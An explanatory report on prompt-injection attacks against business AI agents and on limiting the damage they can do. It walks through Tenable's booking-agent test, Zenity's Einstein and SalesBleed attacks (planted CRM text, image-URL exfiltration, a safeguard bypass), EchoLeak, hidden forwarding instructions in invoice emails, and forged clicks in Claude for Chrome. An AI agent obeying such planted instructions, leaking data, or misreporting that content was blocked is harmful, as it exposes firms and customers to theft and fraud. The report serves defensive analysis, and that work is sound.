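### Tenable's booking agent

The test in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same testers used the same agent to reach two of its tools. Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees create agents without programming. The agent kept its reservations in a SharePoint file, which Tenable had filled with invented names and card numbers. It could create a reservation, fetch one by its number and update one, and its instructions restricted its behavior.

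The testers played the customer and asked the agent which tools it had. It did not tell them. They then reworded the question to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent listed and described every tool.

They then asked for reservations 23 to 25. Tenable had chosen a tool that fetches a single reservation, expecting it to keep each customer to one record at a time. The agent ran the tool repeatedly and returned the card details from all three reservations. This step took only what Tenable calls "a straightforward prompt", without any injection. It worked because neither the agent nor SharePoint checked whether the reservations belonged to the person asking. The reservation number served the same purpose as the file name in Hardy's story, since the customer supplied it and the agent used its own authority to retrieve the record.

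The update tool was meant to let customers change details such as travel dates or the number of guests. It could also edit the price, because Tenable had not limited it to particular fields. The testers used a prompt injection to make the agent change the price from $1,000 to $0. At a real travel firm, exposing the card details would have been an informational impact and changing the price an operational one. The trip would have been free unless someone corrected the record.

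Tenable did not report whose credential the agent used. But if someone acting as a customer could fetch other people's reservations, the credential must have given access to all reservations, as a service account's would.

Tenable reported no response or fix from Microsoft either. Microsoft may not have had much to fix, since Tenable's advice is for the firms that build such agents and concerns permissions those firms set. The test shows what one loosely configured agent would do for the testers who built it, but not how many firms have configured an agent like this. Tenable also sells a product for finding this sort of risk.

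### Einstein and the overwritten contacts

Einstein, an AI assistant in Salesforce's CRM, was harder than usual to attack through indirect injection because it used ordinary code to display each tool result on the employee's screen instead of sending it back to the model. *Prompt Mines*, by Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, reports that the result still stayed in the conversation, so it became part of the model's input as soon as the employee asked a follow-up question.

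An outsider could get instructions to the model by creating a support case, either by emailing the support address or by filling in a public form. The model received only the subject line of each case, and Salesforce limits subject lines to 255 characters, so Zenity spread its instructions across four cases. Einstein displayed only the first three records it retrieved, although the others also entered the conversation, so an employee could never see the planted text.

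In one early test, the planted text made Einstein give false names when the user asked which accounts were available. Nothing in the CRM changed, so the impact was informational.

For the full attack, Zenity assumed a firm whose administrator had added an action called Update Customer Contact. An employee asked Einstein for the open cases and then asked what the first one was about, a natural follow-up. Einstein used its Query Records tool to look up the contacts' identifiers. It then called the update action repeatedly, replacing each customer's contact details with an address from the planted text without giving the employee a chance to stop it.

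Einstein came with no write actions, but an administrator could add the one for editing contacts with two clicks. A firm that had not added it could still have received false answers from Einstein, but its contacts would have stayed intact. Zenity did not specify whether Einstein used the employee's rights or those of a separate account. In either case, the firm had granted the permission to edit contacts, and the attacker needed no login.

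The new addresses could also cause a leak later. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, in the version that Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury presented, each new address encoded the original address and was at a domain the attacker controlled. The firm's future emails to its customers would go to the attacker, who could work out the intended recipient of each one. The operational impact would thus lead to an informational one, exposing messages written after the attack.

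Zenity and Salesforce disagree about whether the flaw has been fixed. Zenity wrote that Salesforce's engineers already knew of the problem and would give no date for a fix, and that "the attack still works". Zenity presented its findings in August 2025 and listed Einstein among the products whose makers had declined to fix them, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*. A Salesforce spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company had fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July 2025, had tested the fix, and considered the flaw no longer exploitable.

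Zenity's post is undated, so it may describe the product before that day, but the conference claim came about four weeks after that day. SecurityWeek printed both positions and did not mention an independent retest. Salesforce's statement is the more precise of the two, but it covers only this attack, not planted text in general.

At the same conference, Zenity demonstrated an attack on Google's Gemini. When a user asked for a customer's bank account, planted text made Gemini give the attacker's instead. No record changed, so the impact was informational, but a user who trusted the answer might have paid the attacker. Google told SecurityWeek that it had recently deployed defences that fix this type of issue.

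### SalesBleed

About a year later, Zenity found another way to exploit planted CRM records, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Zenity named the attack SalesBleed and published it on 24 September 2026, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). The attacker's text arrived through Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that turns public form submissions into leads, or records of possible customers. The text sat in the CRM until an employee asked Agentforce to process the new lead.

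The agent then followed the planted text and used Query Records to look up the firm's accounts. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the agent put the data into the web address of an image in its reply. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker's server, so the agent needed no send tool. Johann Rehberger had demonstrated this use of images on a Bing agent in June 2023, according to Zenity's *zero click attacks when ttps resurface across platforms*.

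Salesforce's Trusted URLs safeguard is supposed to block links and images from unapproved domains, but its check mishandled some domain endings and character sequences. According to Antipov, even after the request had gone out, Agentforce could show the employee a message that it had blocked the content for security reasons. The demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses, but Zenity pointed out that an attacker could have used the planted text to request any data Query Records could reach. The lead also stayed in the CRM, so each later request about it could trigger the attack again.

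Reports differ on whose permission the agent used. Antipov writes that it could reach other records that the user had rights to. A Japanese report, 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, attributes the access to legitimate rights the firm had granted the agent itself, and adds that in Zenity's test environment those rights covered accounts as well as leads. The difference affects what a firm might have lost. A junior salesperson's request could expose only the accounts she could open if the agent used her rights, but could expose accounts she could not see herself if it used its own.

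SalesBleed could also have an operational impact. Agentforce's standard actions for Slack, the workplace messaging service, included one for replying to a thread. Antipov reports that the agent could post such replies without anyone's confirmation and without clearly showing who had prompted them. A planted lead could therefore make the agent post a phishing message, one that tricks readers into giving up passwords or other secrets, in a channel where colleagues would take it for an internal message. Like an investigator reading a service account's log, Slack users could see that the agent had posted but not on whose behalf.

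Zenity reported the problems to Salesforce on 1 June. Poireault says Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs flaw on 18 August, and 三村 and Antipov say the fix was confirmed on 19 August. They add that from 20 August, Slack messages showed who had prompted them, and that by 21 September Zenity had confirmed the remaining fix, which requires a user's approval before the agent posts. Poireault and Antipov quote no statement from Salesforce, so these dates rest on Zenity's account. 三村 found no confirmed criminal use of the attack in the public material.

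The Einstein and SalesBleed attacks both began with a public form and used Query Records to find their targets. SalesBleed could leak account data just by reading records, because the browser sent the data out. Overwriting contacts required an action that an administrator had chosen to add. SalesBleed worked in 2026, which suggests that Salesforce's 2025 fix stopped one attack but did not stop its agents from following instructions in text that strangers put into the CRM.

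### EchoLeak and the forwarded invoice

The research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack in which one crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data, on 11 June 2025, according to Zenity. Copilot searches a firm's mail and files with the permissions of the employee using it, so the attacker could obtain only what that employee could open, though at many firms that is a great deal.

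The impact of EchoLeak, a demonstration by researchers, was informational because Copilot did not have to send an email or edit a file. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and said that it had fixed the problem on its own servers and that no customers had been affected.

The invoice fraud of October 2026 was a real attack. The email-security company Sublime observed it on 22 October and published a report four days later. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the report among its latest research, and Trent (2026) summarises the findings in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The emails went mainly to financial controllers, who manage a company's accounts. They contained invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company, and messages that appeared to come from the target's own chief executive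 or co-founder. An expiring 10% discount put pressure on the reader, and an invented chain of earlier replies made the request look like part of a conversation. The emails also contained hidden text, which was unrelated to stealing data.

Up to this point it was ordinary invoice fraud. But the attackers had also hidden an instruction in each email, making the text invisible on the page and writing it in special characters that mail programs do not display but a model may still process. The instruction was for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email, with the invoice attached, to an accounts payable address at the same company. The address included a variation of the controller's username, so the attackers seem to have researched their targets.

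Sublime calls an attack of this kind "direct" because it is meant to make an agent act. It uses "indirect" for hidden text meant to make a security filter pass a malicious email. In NIST's terms both are indirect, since the attacker is not the agent's user. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that nearly all the injections Sublime had seen in real email up to June 2026 were attempts to fool filters.

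Forwarding the invoice would have disclosed nothing, because the attackers wrote the email and the copy would have stayed inside the company. The impact would have been operational, because the agent would have sent a message that the controller did not want to send. If the agent worked in her mailbox with her rights, the invoice would have reached accounts payable from her address, and a clerk who would question an invoice from a stranger might well pay one from the controller. The agent would not need permission to make payments because, as with the drafted payment request, a person with proper authority would make the payment because of a false belief.

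Trent describes no case in which an agent forwarded the invoice, or in which forwarding it led to a payment. Sublime tried the emails on several models, and Trent reports that some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and others identified the injection and recommended reporting the email. These tests don't show what an agent with a forwarding tool would have done. Sublime's system detected the campaign, but software makers had no product flaw to fix, because the attackers had not targeted any particular company's agent.

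## How the scope of access sets the size of the damage

The harm an attacker can do through an agent depends on the agent's scope of access, meaning which tools it has, what each tool may reach, and what the agent may do without asking a person. To obey the hidden instruction in the October 2026 invoice emails, an agent would have needed only a tool for forwarding mail. If it had also had a payment tool, a similar instruction might have made it pay the $88,000 itself.

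### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Functionality is the set of operations that the agent's tools offer. Permissions are what the account behind a tool may do in the mail system or CRM. Autonomy is how much the agent may do before a person checks it. The table gives an example of each excess.

| Excess | Email | CRM |
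| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions | A tool for summarising mail can also send and delete it | A tool for merging contacts stays connected after the developer has stopped using it |
| Permissions | A tool for one employee's mail signs in with an account that can open every mailbox | A lookup tool signs in with an account that can also edit and delete records |
| Autonomy | The agent sends its drafts without review | The agent deletes contacts without confirmation |

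Developers can accidentally give an agent functions it doesn't need. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer wants an agent to read documents and installs a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. In another, a developer tries out a tool, replaces it with a better one and leaves the old one available to the agent.

Limiting any one of an assistant's functions, permissions or autonomy can be enough to stop an attack. OWASP gives the example of a mail-summarising assistant that a planted email causes to forward sensitive messages to an attacker. It says the developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, by signing in to the mail service with read-only access, or by having the user review and send every draft. Read-only access is more reliable than a read-only tool, because the mail service would reject any attempt to send a message, whichever tool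 made it.

OWASP lists logging, monitoring and rate limits separately. These reduce the damage from excessive agency by giving someone time to notice it, but they do not prevent it.

### The 2026 ranking

Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks to third in the 2026 edition. Earlier editions relied on the judgment of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the software-security company ReversingLabs. Automatic classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort by type of risk.

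The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of each risk's final position and the incident data for one-quarter. OWASP's project leaders wanted the data to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote, but they did not want a single noisy year to override the judgment of hundreds of people. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to firms working hard to block injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach the public databases.

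Other weights would probably have changed the ranking of excessive agency much less. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Zenity's Michael Bargury calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly, though Zenity sells security for agents and so has an interest in the subject.

The ranking does not measure the cost of an incident, and a higher place does not necessarily mean that each agent has become more dangerous. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another security company, told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first drew up the list, but that agents with memory and tools had become normal by 2026. More agents would produce more incidents even if developers had not become more careless with permissions.

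### "Act without asking"

A flaw in Claude for Chrome shows how much autonomy can matter when functions and permissions stay the same. Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude models read pages and act on websites where the user is signed in. In July 2026 the security company Manifold reported that another extension could start Claude tasks by forging a click on claude.ai. Claude's extension did not check whether a person or a program had made the click, according to The Hacker News (2026).

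The attacker could not write instructions for Claude because Anthropic had restricted outside requests to nine fixed tasks since May, after an earlier flaw. One task reads the user's Gmail, and another, according to TechRadar, changes sales leads in Salesforce. Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, though it also resembles the misuse of Hardy's compiler.

By default, Claude asked for approval before acting, so a forged task could not read anything until the user clicked a box. Manifold, which discovered the flaw, rated it 7.7 out of 10 ("High") in that mode. With "Act without asking" switched on, the task ran with no prompt, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6 ("Critical"). The nine tasks and the user's signed-in accounts were the same in both modes. The scores are Manifold's own assessment of severity, and it did not measure losses.

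Manifold also found that a parameter in the web address of Claude's side panel could turn off the approval step. Only the extension could build such an address, so an outsider could not exploit this directly, though another flaw might make it possible. Anthropic closed that report, saying the extension set the parameter only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. It also closed the report on forged clicks, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News unpacked the version current in July and found both weaknesses still there, with no patch as of 14 July.

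Anthropic later made automatic approval the default. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier now compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that do not match, though users can switch this off and approve actions themselves. The check is suited to stopping attacks in which a web page diverts Claude from its task. It may be less useful against a forged click, which makes the attacker's task look like the user's own request. The announcement does not mention the forged clicks.

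### Narrower limits

Permission to "edit contacts" or "send email" is still broad. A developer can also restrict which records an agent reaches, which fields it edits, whom it emails, how much money it moves and how often it acts.

A limit on records might confine a support agent to the customer whose case it is handling. OWASP gives the example of a product recommendation agent, which needs to read a database's products table but no other table. A limit on fields would let an agent correct a phone number but not change the bank details. Tenable's booking agent had no such limit, so its update tool could also edit the price.

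For email, the most useful limit is often on recipients. An agent that answers enquiries may need to write only to the people who sent them. Allowing it to write to any colleague is less safe than it seems, because the October 2026 invoice emails contained requests to forward to an address inside the target's own company.

Payments need both an individual limit and a total limit. If an agent can refund at most €50 at a time but has no limit on the total, an attacker can ask for a hundred refunds.

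Rate limits have to count the agent's calls as well as the user's messages. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. He recommends budgets for each user and session, along with limits on steps, tool calls and concurrent operations.

### Leaks and harmful changes need different combinations

A tool that looks harmless on its own can become dangerous when an agent also has access to another. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the best-known combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. If any one of these is missing, the attacker cannot complete the theft.

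A single tool can combine private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. An email tool has all three if it can send mail as well as read it. Willison also points to a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read public comments that an attacker might have written, open private projects, and publish changes containing what it had read. An employee who connects several tools can create the same combination even if no supplier has made a mistake. Willison warns that suppliers cannot protect users who mix tools this way.

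Vendors fixed almost all the product flaws on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That doesn't stop an attacker from altering records inside the firm. Even if Salesforce had blocked every route by which Einstein could send data to an outsider, planted text could still have made Einstein overwrite the firm's contacts.

A harmful change needs only untrusted content and one write tool. A read tool often helps, as it did in the attack on Einstein, but an attacker who can guess customer numbers could do without one.

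Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover such changes. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them.

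Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The bot lacks [A] if it reads mail only from trusted senders, and [B] if it works in a test environment without real data. Meta also treats it as lacking [C] if it can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. In the last case the bot can still send email, so the properties are matters of degree.

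In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of state changes because the trifecta covered only stolen data, and injection could do "even nastier" things. But he soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of reading untrusted text [A] and being able to change state [C] as "safe". He thought an agent with both properties could do harm without access to anything private. A revised diagram, described in a copy of his post on the AI-tools site Glama (2025), labels each pair of properties "Lower risk" and all three together "Danger".

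How serious the objection is depends on what counts as a sensitive system. Suppose an agent reads requests from a public web form and manages a community hall's bookings. The calendar is public, so the agent has no private data, but planted text could make it cancel every booking. The rule lets this agent run unsupervised if the calendar is not a sensitive system. But if any system that people rely on is sensitive, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision, as does almost every agent through which planted text could have an operational impact. The second reading is safer, but it mostly limits unsupervised agents with [A] and [C] to work in which their changes hardly matter. The shop's agent, which edits customer records in response to messages from the public, has all three properties on either reading.

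Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, as long as an attacker can never complete the chain from untrusted input to harmful action. For example, an agent might search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Starting a fresh session also removes untrusted input, but only if the earlier session left nothing behind. Text that an agent copied from a web form into the CRM on Monday is still untrusted when another session reads it on Tuesday.

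Meta presents the rule as a supplement to giving agents only the privileges they need, and says it does not address excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

### A bound on the damage

The trifecta and the Rule of Two help a developer decide whether an agent is open to serious attack. Neither gives the size of the loss, and an agent that can edit twenty contacts has the same properties as one that can edit twenty thousand. A simple formula gives a rough upper limit, the damage bound:

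*D* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min(*n*<sub>*i*</sub>, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> × *T*) × *v*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The letters have new meanings here. For each tool *i*, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of items the tool can reach, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of calls it can make in an hour, and *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the cost of the damage to one item. *T* is the number of hours until someone stops the agent. If each call affects one item, the tool can affect at most *r*<sub>*i*</sub> × *T* items before the agent is stopped, and never more than the *n*<sub>*i*</sub> it can reach. The most damage the tool can do is the smaller of these two numbers multiplied by *v*<sub>*i*</sub>. The bound is the sum of these amounts for all the agent's tools.

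Each of OWASP's three parts affects different terms. Removing a function removes a tool from the sum. Narrowing permissions reduces the number of items the agent can reach or the harm it can do to each. Reducing autonomy slows the agent down, because it has to wait for a person, and may also shorten the time before somebody notices.

Take an invented firm whose agent can edit 20,000 contacts at a rate of 600 updates an hour. An attacker makes it start overwriting addresses at nine in the morning, someone stops it at five in the afternoon, and each contact costs €3 to repair. In eight hours the agent can make 600 × 8 = 4,800 updates, which is fewer than 20,000, so the bound is

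min(20,000, 4,800) × €3 = €14,400.

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Contacts affected | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,800 | €14,400 |
| The agent can reach 10,000 contacts | 4,800 | €14,400 |
| The agent can reach 500 contacts | 500 | €1,500 |
| The limit is 60 updates an hour | 480 | €1,440 |
| Someone stops the agent after 1 hour | 600 | €1,800 |
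| Someone stops the agent after 72 hours | 20,000 | €60,000 |
| The agent can edit only a field that costs €1 to repair | 4,800 | €4,800 |

At 600 updates an hour, the agent can change only 4,800 contacts in an eight-hour attack, so halving its reach from 20,000 contacts to 10,000 makes no difference. Over a long weekend it has time to change all 20,000, which takes a little over 33 hours, so halving its reach would reduce the bound on the damage from €60,000 to €30,000. A firm that cannot count on noticing an attack within a day therefore gains more from restricting the records an agent can reach than a firm that watches its agents closely does.

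Now suppose the agent also has a refund tool. It can refund any of 2,000 past orders, at up to €50 each and 30 an hour. In eight hours it can make 240 refunds, worth €12,000, which brings the total bound to €26,400. If the firm sets a cap of €1,000 on each day's refunds, the refund part becomes

min(min(*n*, *r* × *T*) × *v*, *C* × *d*),

where *C* is the daily cap and *d* is the number of calendar days on which the attack runs. For an attack within one working day this is €1,000, and the total falls to €15,400. Over 72 hours the difference is far larger. Without the cap the agent could refund all 2,000 orders, at a cost of €100,000, while with the cap it could refund at most €4,000, even if the attack touched four calendar days.

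The €1,000 daily cap limits how much money the firm loses, but it also lets an attacker block legitimate refunds. At 30 refunds an hour, an attacker can reach the cap in forty minutes, and customers with valid claims then have to wait until the next day.

Some tools have no fixed number of items to act on. An agent that can email any address in the world will never run out of recipients, so the number of messages it sends depends only on how fast it sends them and for how long. The same is true of calls to an API that charges for each request. Rate limits matter most for tools like these.

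### One call that affects everything

The example assumes that each call changes one contact. Many business systems also accept bulk operations, which change or fetch many records at once. If a call can affect up to *b* items, the term for that tool becomes

min(*n*, *r* × *b* × *T*) × *v*.

With batches of 200, the agent needs 100 calls to change all 20,000 contacts, which takes ten minutes at 600 calls an hour. If one call can update every contact that matches a condition, the attacker can choose a condition that all the contacts meet, and the first call does the full €60,000 of damage. Lowering the limit to one call an hour would not reduce that damage, and neither would an employee noticing within a minute.

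A bulk query does the same for leaks. An agent that fetches customers one at a time needs 20,000 calls to collect the whole list, and the firm could notice the sudden run of lookups. With a bulk query, the agent can get the same list in one call and send it out in one email. Tenable's agent had to call its tool once for each reservation, so a limit on calls would at least have slowed the testers down. The limit would not have slowed them if the tool had accepted any database query the model wrote.

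Bulk operations also matter to a dispute about how to make agents safer. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize, a software company, told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical of the high ranking for excessive agency, because an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. He accepts in principle the advice to contain damage, but expects firms to respond with ever more gates and approval steps. He would rather they learned to detect failures quickly, find the cause and let the system adapt. That approach reduces *T* in the formula. It could work well where damage builds up over hours, as with the 4,800 contacts, but detection comes too late when the first call does all the damage. The firm then needs to limit how many items one call can affect, or how many the agent can reach at all.

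### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one cost for every item, but an attacker will look for the items worth most. A wrong phone number may cost €3 to repair, while a wrong account number for a supplier may cost the firm its next payment to that supplier. The result is an upper limit only if *v* is the highest cost of any item within reach, and if *v* is an average, the result is an estimate. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". That holds for most records in a CRM, but it would not hold for the invoice fraud, in which forwarding a single email might have been enough.

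The rate has to cover every session in which the agent can act. If the limit of 600 updates an hour applies to each session, and forty salespeople each ask their agent about the same planted lead, the combined rate is 24,000 an hour, enough to overwrite all 20,000 contacts in fifty minutes. Adding up the damage possible through each tool can overstate the total, for instance when the tools share a single limit on calls, but the sum is still a valid upper bound.

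Some costs do not grow with the number of records. A firm may have to pay investigators and lawyers a similar amount whether an agent changed 50 contacts or 5,000. The formula also leaves out how likely an attack is to succeed, so the €14,400 is not an expected loss. An agent with a bound of €60,000 that attackers can rarely steer may be a smaller risk than one with a bound of €10,000 that follows the instructions in half of the planted emails.

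The largest omission is harm to people outside the firm. The €3 covers an employee's time to restore an address, but not the harm to a customer whose medicine went to the wrong house, or to one whose private correspondence went to the attacker, as could have happened in Zenity's attack on Einstein. People who receive phishing messages sent from the firm's mailbox also bear losses that may never appear in its accounts. A firm that limits access based only on its own repair costs will tend to give its agents more access than it would if it had to pay for everyone's losses.

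## Whether the damage can be undone, noticed and contained

The €3 repair cost for an overwritten contact applies only if someone notices the wrong address before anyone uses it and while the firm still has the right one. Otherwise, the same 4,800 changes can cost far more.

### Four properties of severity

Calling an incident "severe" runs together properties that can vary independently. Four of them matter here:

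- whether the firm can reverse the effect;
- whether anyone notices it, and how soon;
- whether it sets off further steps in other software without a person deciding to take them;
- whether it falls on people outside the organisation.

The table applies them to five things an agent might do at a typical firm.

| Effect | Reversible? | Noticed? | Automatic steps? | Outsiders harmed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
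| Leaked price list | No | Often never, as nothing is missing | Rarely | Little, unless it shows customers' private terms |
| Altered contact address | The field is, but not what went to the wrong address | Often only when the customer complains | Often, as shipping and billing software copy the address | Yes, the customer |
| Deleted folder | Usually, for a limited time | Soon, if staff use it | Sometimes, as synced computers delete their copies | Little, unless outsiders share it |
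| Sent email | No | By the recipient, but perhaps not the sender | Sometimes, such as opening a support case | Yes, if the recipient is an outsider who believes it |
| Completed payment | Only if the recipient or a bank cooperates | At the next check of the accounts | Often, such as marking an invoice as paid | Yes, if the real supplier goes unpaid |

Of these effects, only the price list leak is always purely informational. The leak is harder to notice than the folder deletion, and harder to reverse because a competitor cannot be made to forget the prices. But an altered address is worse for customers and more likely to spread through the firm's software, so neither informational nor operational impact is worse on all four properties.

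Reversing an effect often depends on noticing it in time, because many systems keep deleted or overwritten data for only a fixed number of days. If a firm opens a folder only once a year for its audit, it is unlikely to notice that the folder was deleted before a 30-day trash bin permanently removes it.

### Restoring a record and undoing its consequences

If the shop's agent changes a customer's address on Monday and an employee corrects it on Friday, the CRM is right again, but Wednesday's parcel has still gone to the wrong address. In Zenity's attack on Einstein, restoring the contacts would have stopped new emails from going to the attacker, but it would not have retrieved the emails he already had.

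Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, build this distinction into their definition of exact restoration. It requires that the system has a full record of the earlier state, that whoever makes the repair already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The altered address fails the last condition once a courier delivers the parcel.

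Restoring a record can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the file they tried. A merge that used the saved copy to remove only the agent's edit preserved the other writer's work. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

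They found the same problem in a small database. Deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row someone had since added. A firm that restores its whole CRM from Sunday's backup would likewise lose every genuine change of address made since Sunday. To restore only the affected fields, the firm needs a log of what the agent changed.

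### Undo and damage confinement in GoEx

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the proposed action beforehand. Their program, the Gorilla Execution Engine or GoEx, therefore lets an agent act first and a person check afterwards. This makes sense only if the person can reverse a mistake or the possible harm is small enough to accept, so GoEx offers "undo" and "damage confinement".

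For API calls, GoEx pairs each action with an undo action. It looks up the undo action in a table, and if there is none, a language model writes one. GoEx then records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal isn't guaranteed to work the first time. A developer who needs a guarantee can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to the actions in it. The undo action also has to match the details of the original call. For example, a command for deleting Slack messages may take the number of messages as an argument, and if that number is wrong, the command could delete a colleague's messages too.

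GoEx offers two ways to undo a change to a database. A model can write a command that reverses the change, and GoEx tests that command on a small mock-up of the database. Or GoEx can leave the change unfinished until the user confirms or cancels it. The database then guarantees a clean reversal, but other users may have to wait. For files, GoEx uses Git, a program that keeps earlier versions.

Damage confinement is for actions that can't be undone. Patil and colleagues give the example of sending an email, which "isn't really reversible", so a user might let an agent read mail but not send it. GoEx also releases only the credentials for the service that the user's request mentions, so a request to post on Slack does not give the agent access to a bank account. That would stop a planted instruction to make a payment during a Slack task, but not one to post a phishing message on Slack.

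Patil and colleagues also give deleting a Slack message as an example of undoing an action. Waghmare and Sufi instead class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Their rule is safer for confidential content because a reader may remember or copy a message before the sender deletes it. GoEx's approach also depends on the user examining the result, but an attacker can choose a change that looks ordinary, such as one new address among thousands.

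### Later work on undo

Developers have to prepare to undo an action before it happens. *CoAgent* (2026), which coordinates several agents working at once, gives the example of a command that deletes a database, where nobody can reconstruct the contents from the command afterwards. Its reversible tools therefore save whatever a reversal would need before they act, and each has a separate script for restoring the earlier state. Tools that send external mail or make payments have no such script, so CoAgent holds their calls until the agents ahead in its ordering have finished.

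*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same caution to a whole task. The system makes an agent's file changes in a temporary copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox, then checks the entire sequence before releasing anything. In the paper's example, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, and only the sequence shows that the message derives from a secret. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before the harmful effect took hold, while adaptations of existing defences stopped 14. An email in the outbox is easy to cancel, but once Cordon releases it, the system can only keep a record to help with the clean-up.

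Resetting an agent does not undo the changes it has made to outside systems. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates these changes from the information the agent has accumulated. If a developer restores an agent to a checkpoint from before it paid an invoice, the payment is not reversed, and the agent may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) deals with this by logging every irreversible call. When a restored agent repeats one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without running the call. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, it blocks the call.

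A lost confirmation can cause the same double payment. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 12 workflows with and without a fault in which an action succeeded but the agent received no confirmation. Agents built on two small open models completed 83.5% of the runs without the fault. When the fault occurred, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying the action duplicated an outside effect, such as a charge, in 53.3% of trials.

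One remedy is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service can ignore a repeat. With these keys, every wire transfer and subscription renewal in UndoBench recovered correctly. But only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised the keys, and duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of all trials that used them. The faults in these trials were accidental, but an agent repairing the damage from an attack could also reissue a refund that has already gone through.

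*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works exposed any rollback mechanism. The survey covered publications, so its count does not show how many commercial products offer one.

### Corrections and refunds

Some actions cannot be undone, and a firm can only reduce the harm afterward. It can send a correction after a false email, but some readers may already have acted on the first message. It can refund a customer whom its agent charged by mistake, but the refund does not cover any overdraft fee the charge caused. If it pays the wrong account, it has to ask a bank or the recipient to return the money.

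Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if a known further step leads to a result the user accepts, at a cost with a known limit, so having a refund command is not enough. Of the 536 agent tools in their draft register, 203 change something. They label 31 of those restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover from and 115 irreversible. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools from the register with AI assistance, the ratings matched the draft in 75 cases and were stricter in 67.

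Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn such judgments into a score that their program calculates before an agent acts. For an action with only a compensating step, the score is

*φ* = *w*(1 − *ℓ*),

where *w* is how confident the person who wrote the rule is in it, from just above 0 to 1, and *ℓ* is the share of value that compensation fails to recover. If *w* is 1 and a cancellation fee gives *ℓ* = 0.3, the score is 0.7. POLAR refuses anything below 0.80. Irreversible actions score 0, and a sequence of actions takes the score of its worst step, so one irreversible step is enough for a refusal.

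This caution can make agents worse at their tasks. In simulated customer-service tasks, POLAR improved the average score in eight of 18 combinations of model and industry. It helped four of six models with airline bookings, but one larger model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure how well the agents did their jobs, and Kang and colleagues note that the scores do not directly measure prevented harm.

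A firm can also limit the damage from some leaks. If it notices a stolen password in time, it can change the password before the thief uses it. It cannot do the same for a leaked price list, although the list becomes less useful as prices change.

### The Replit deletion

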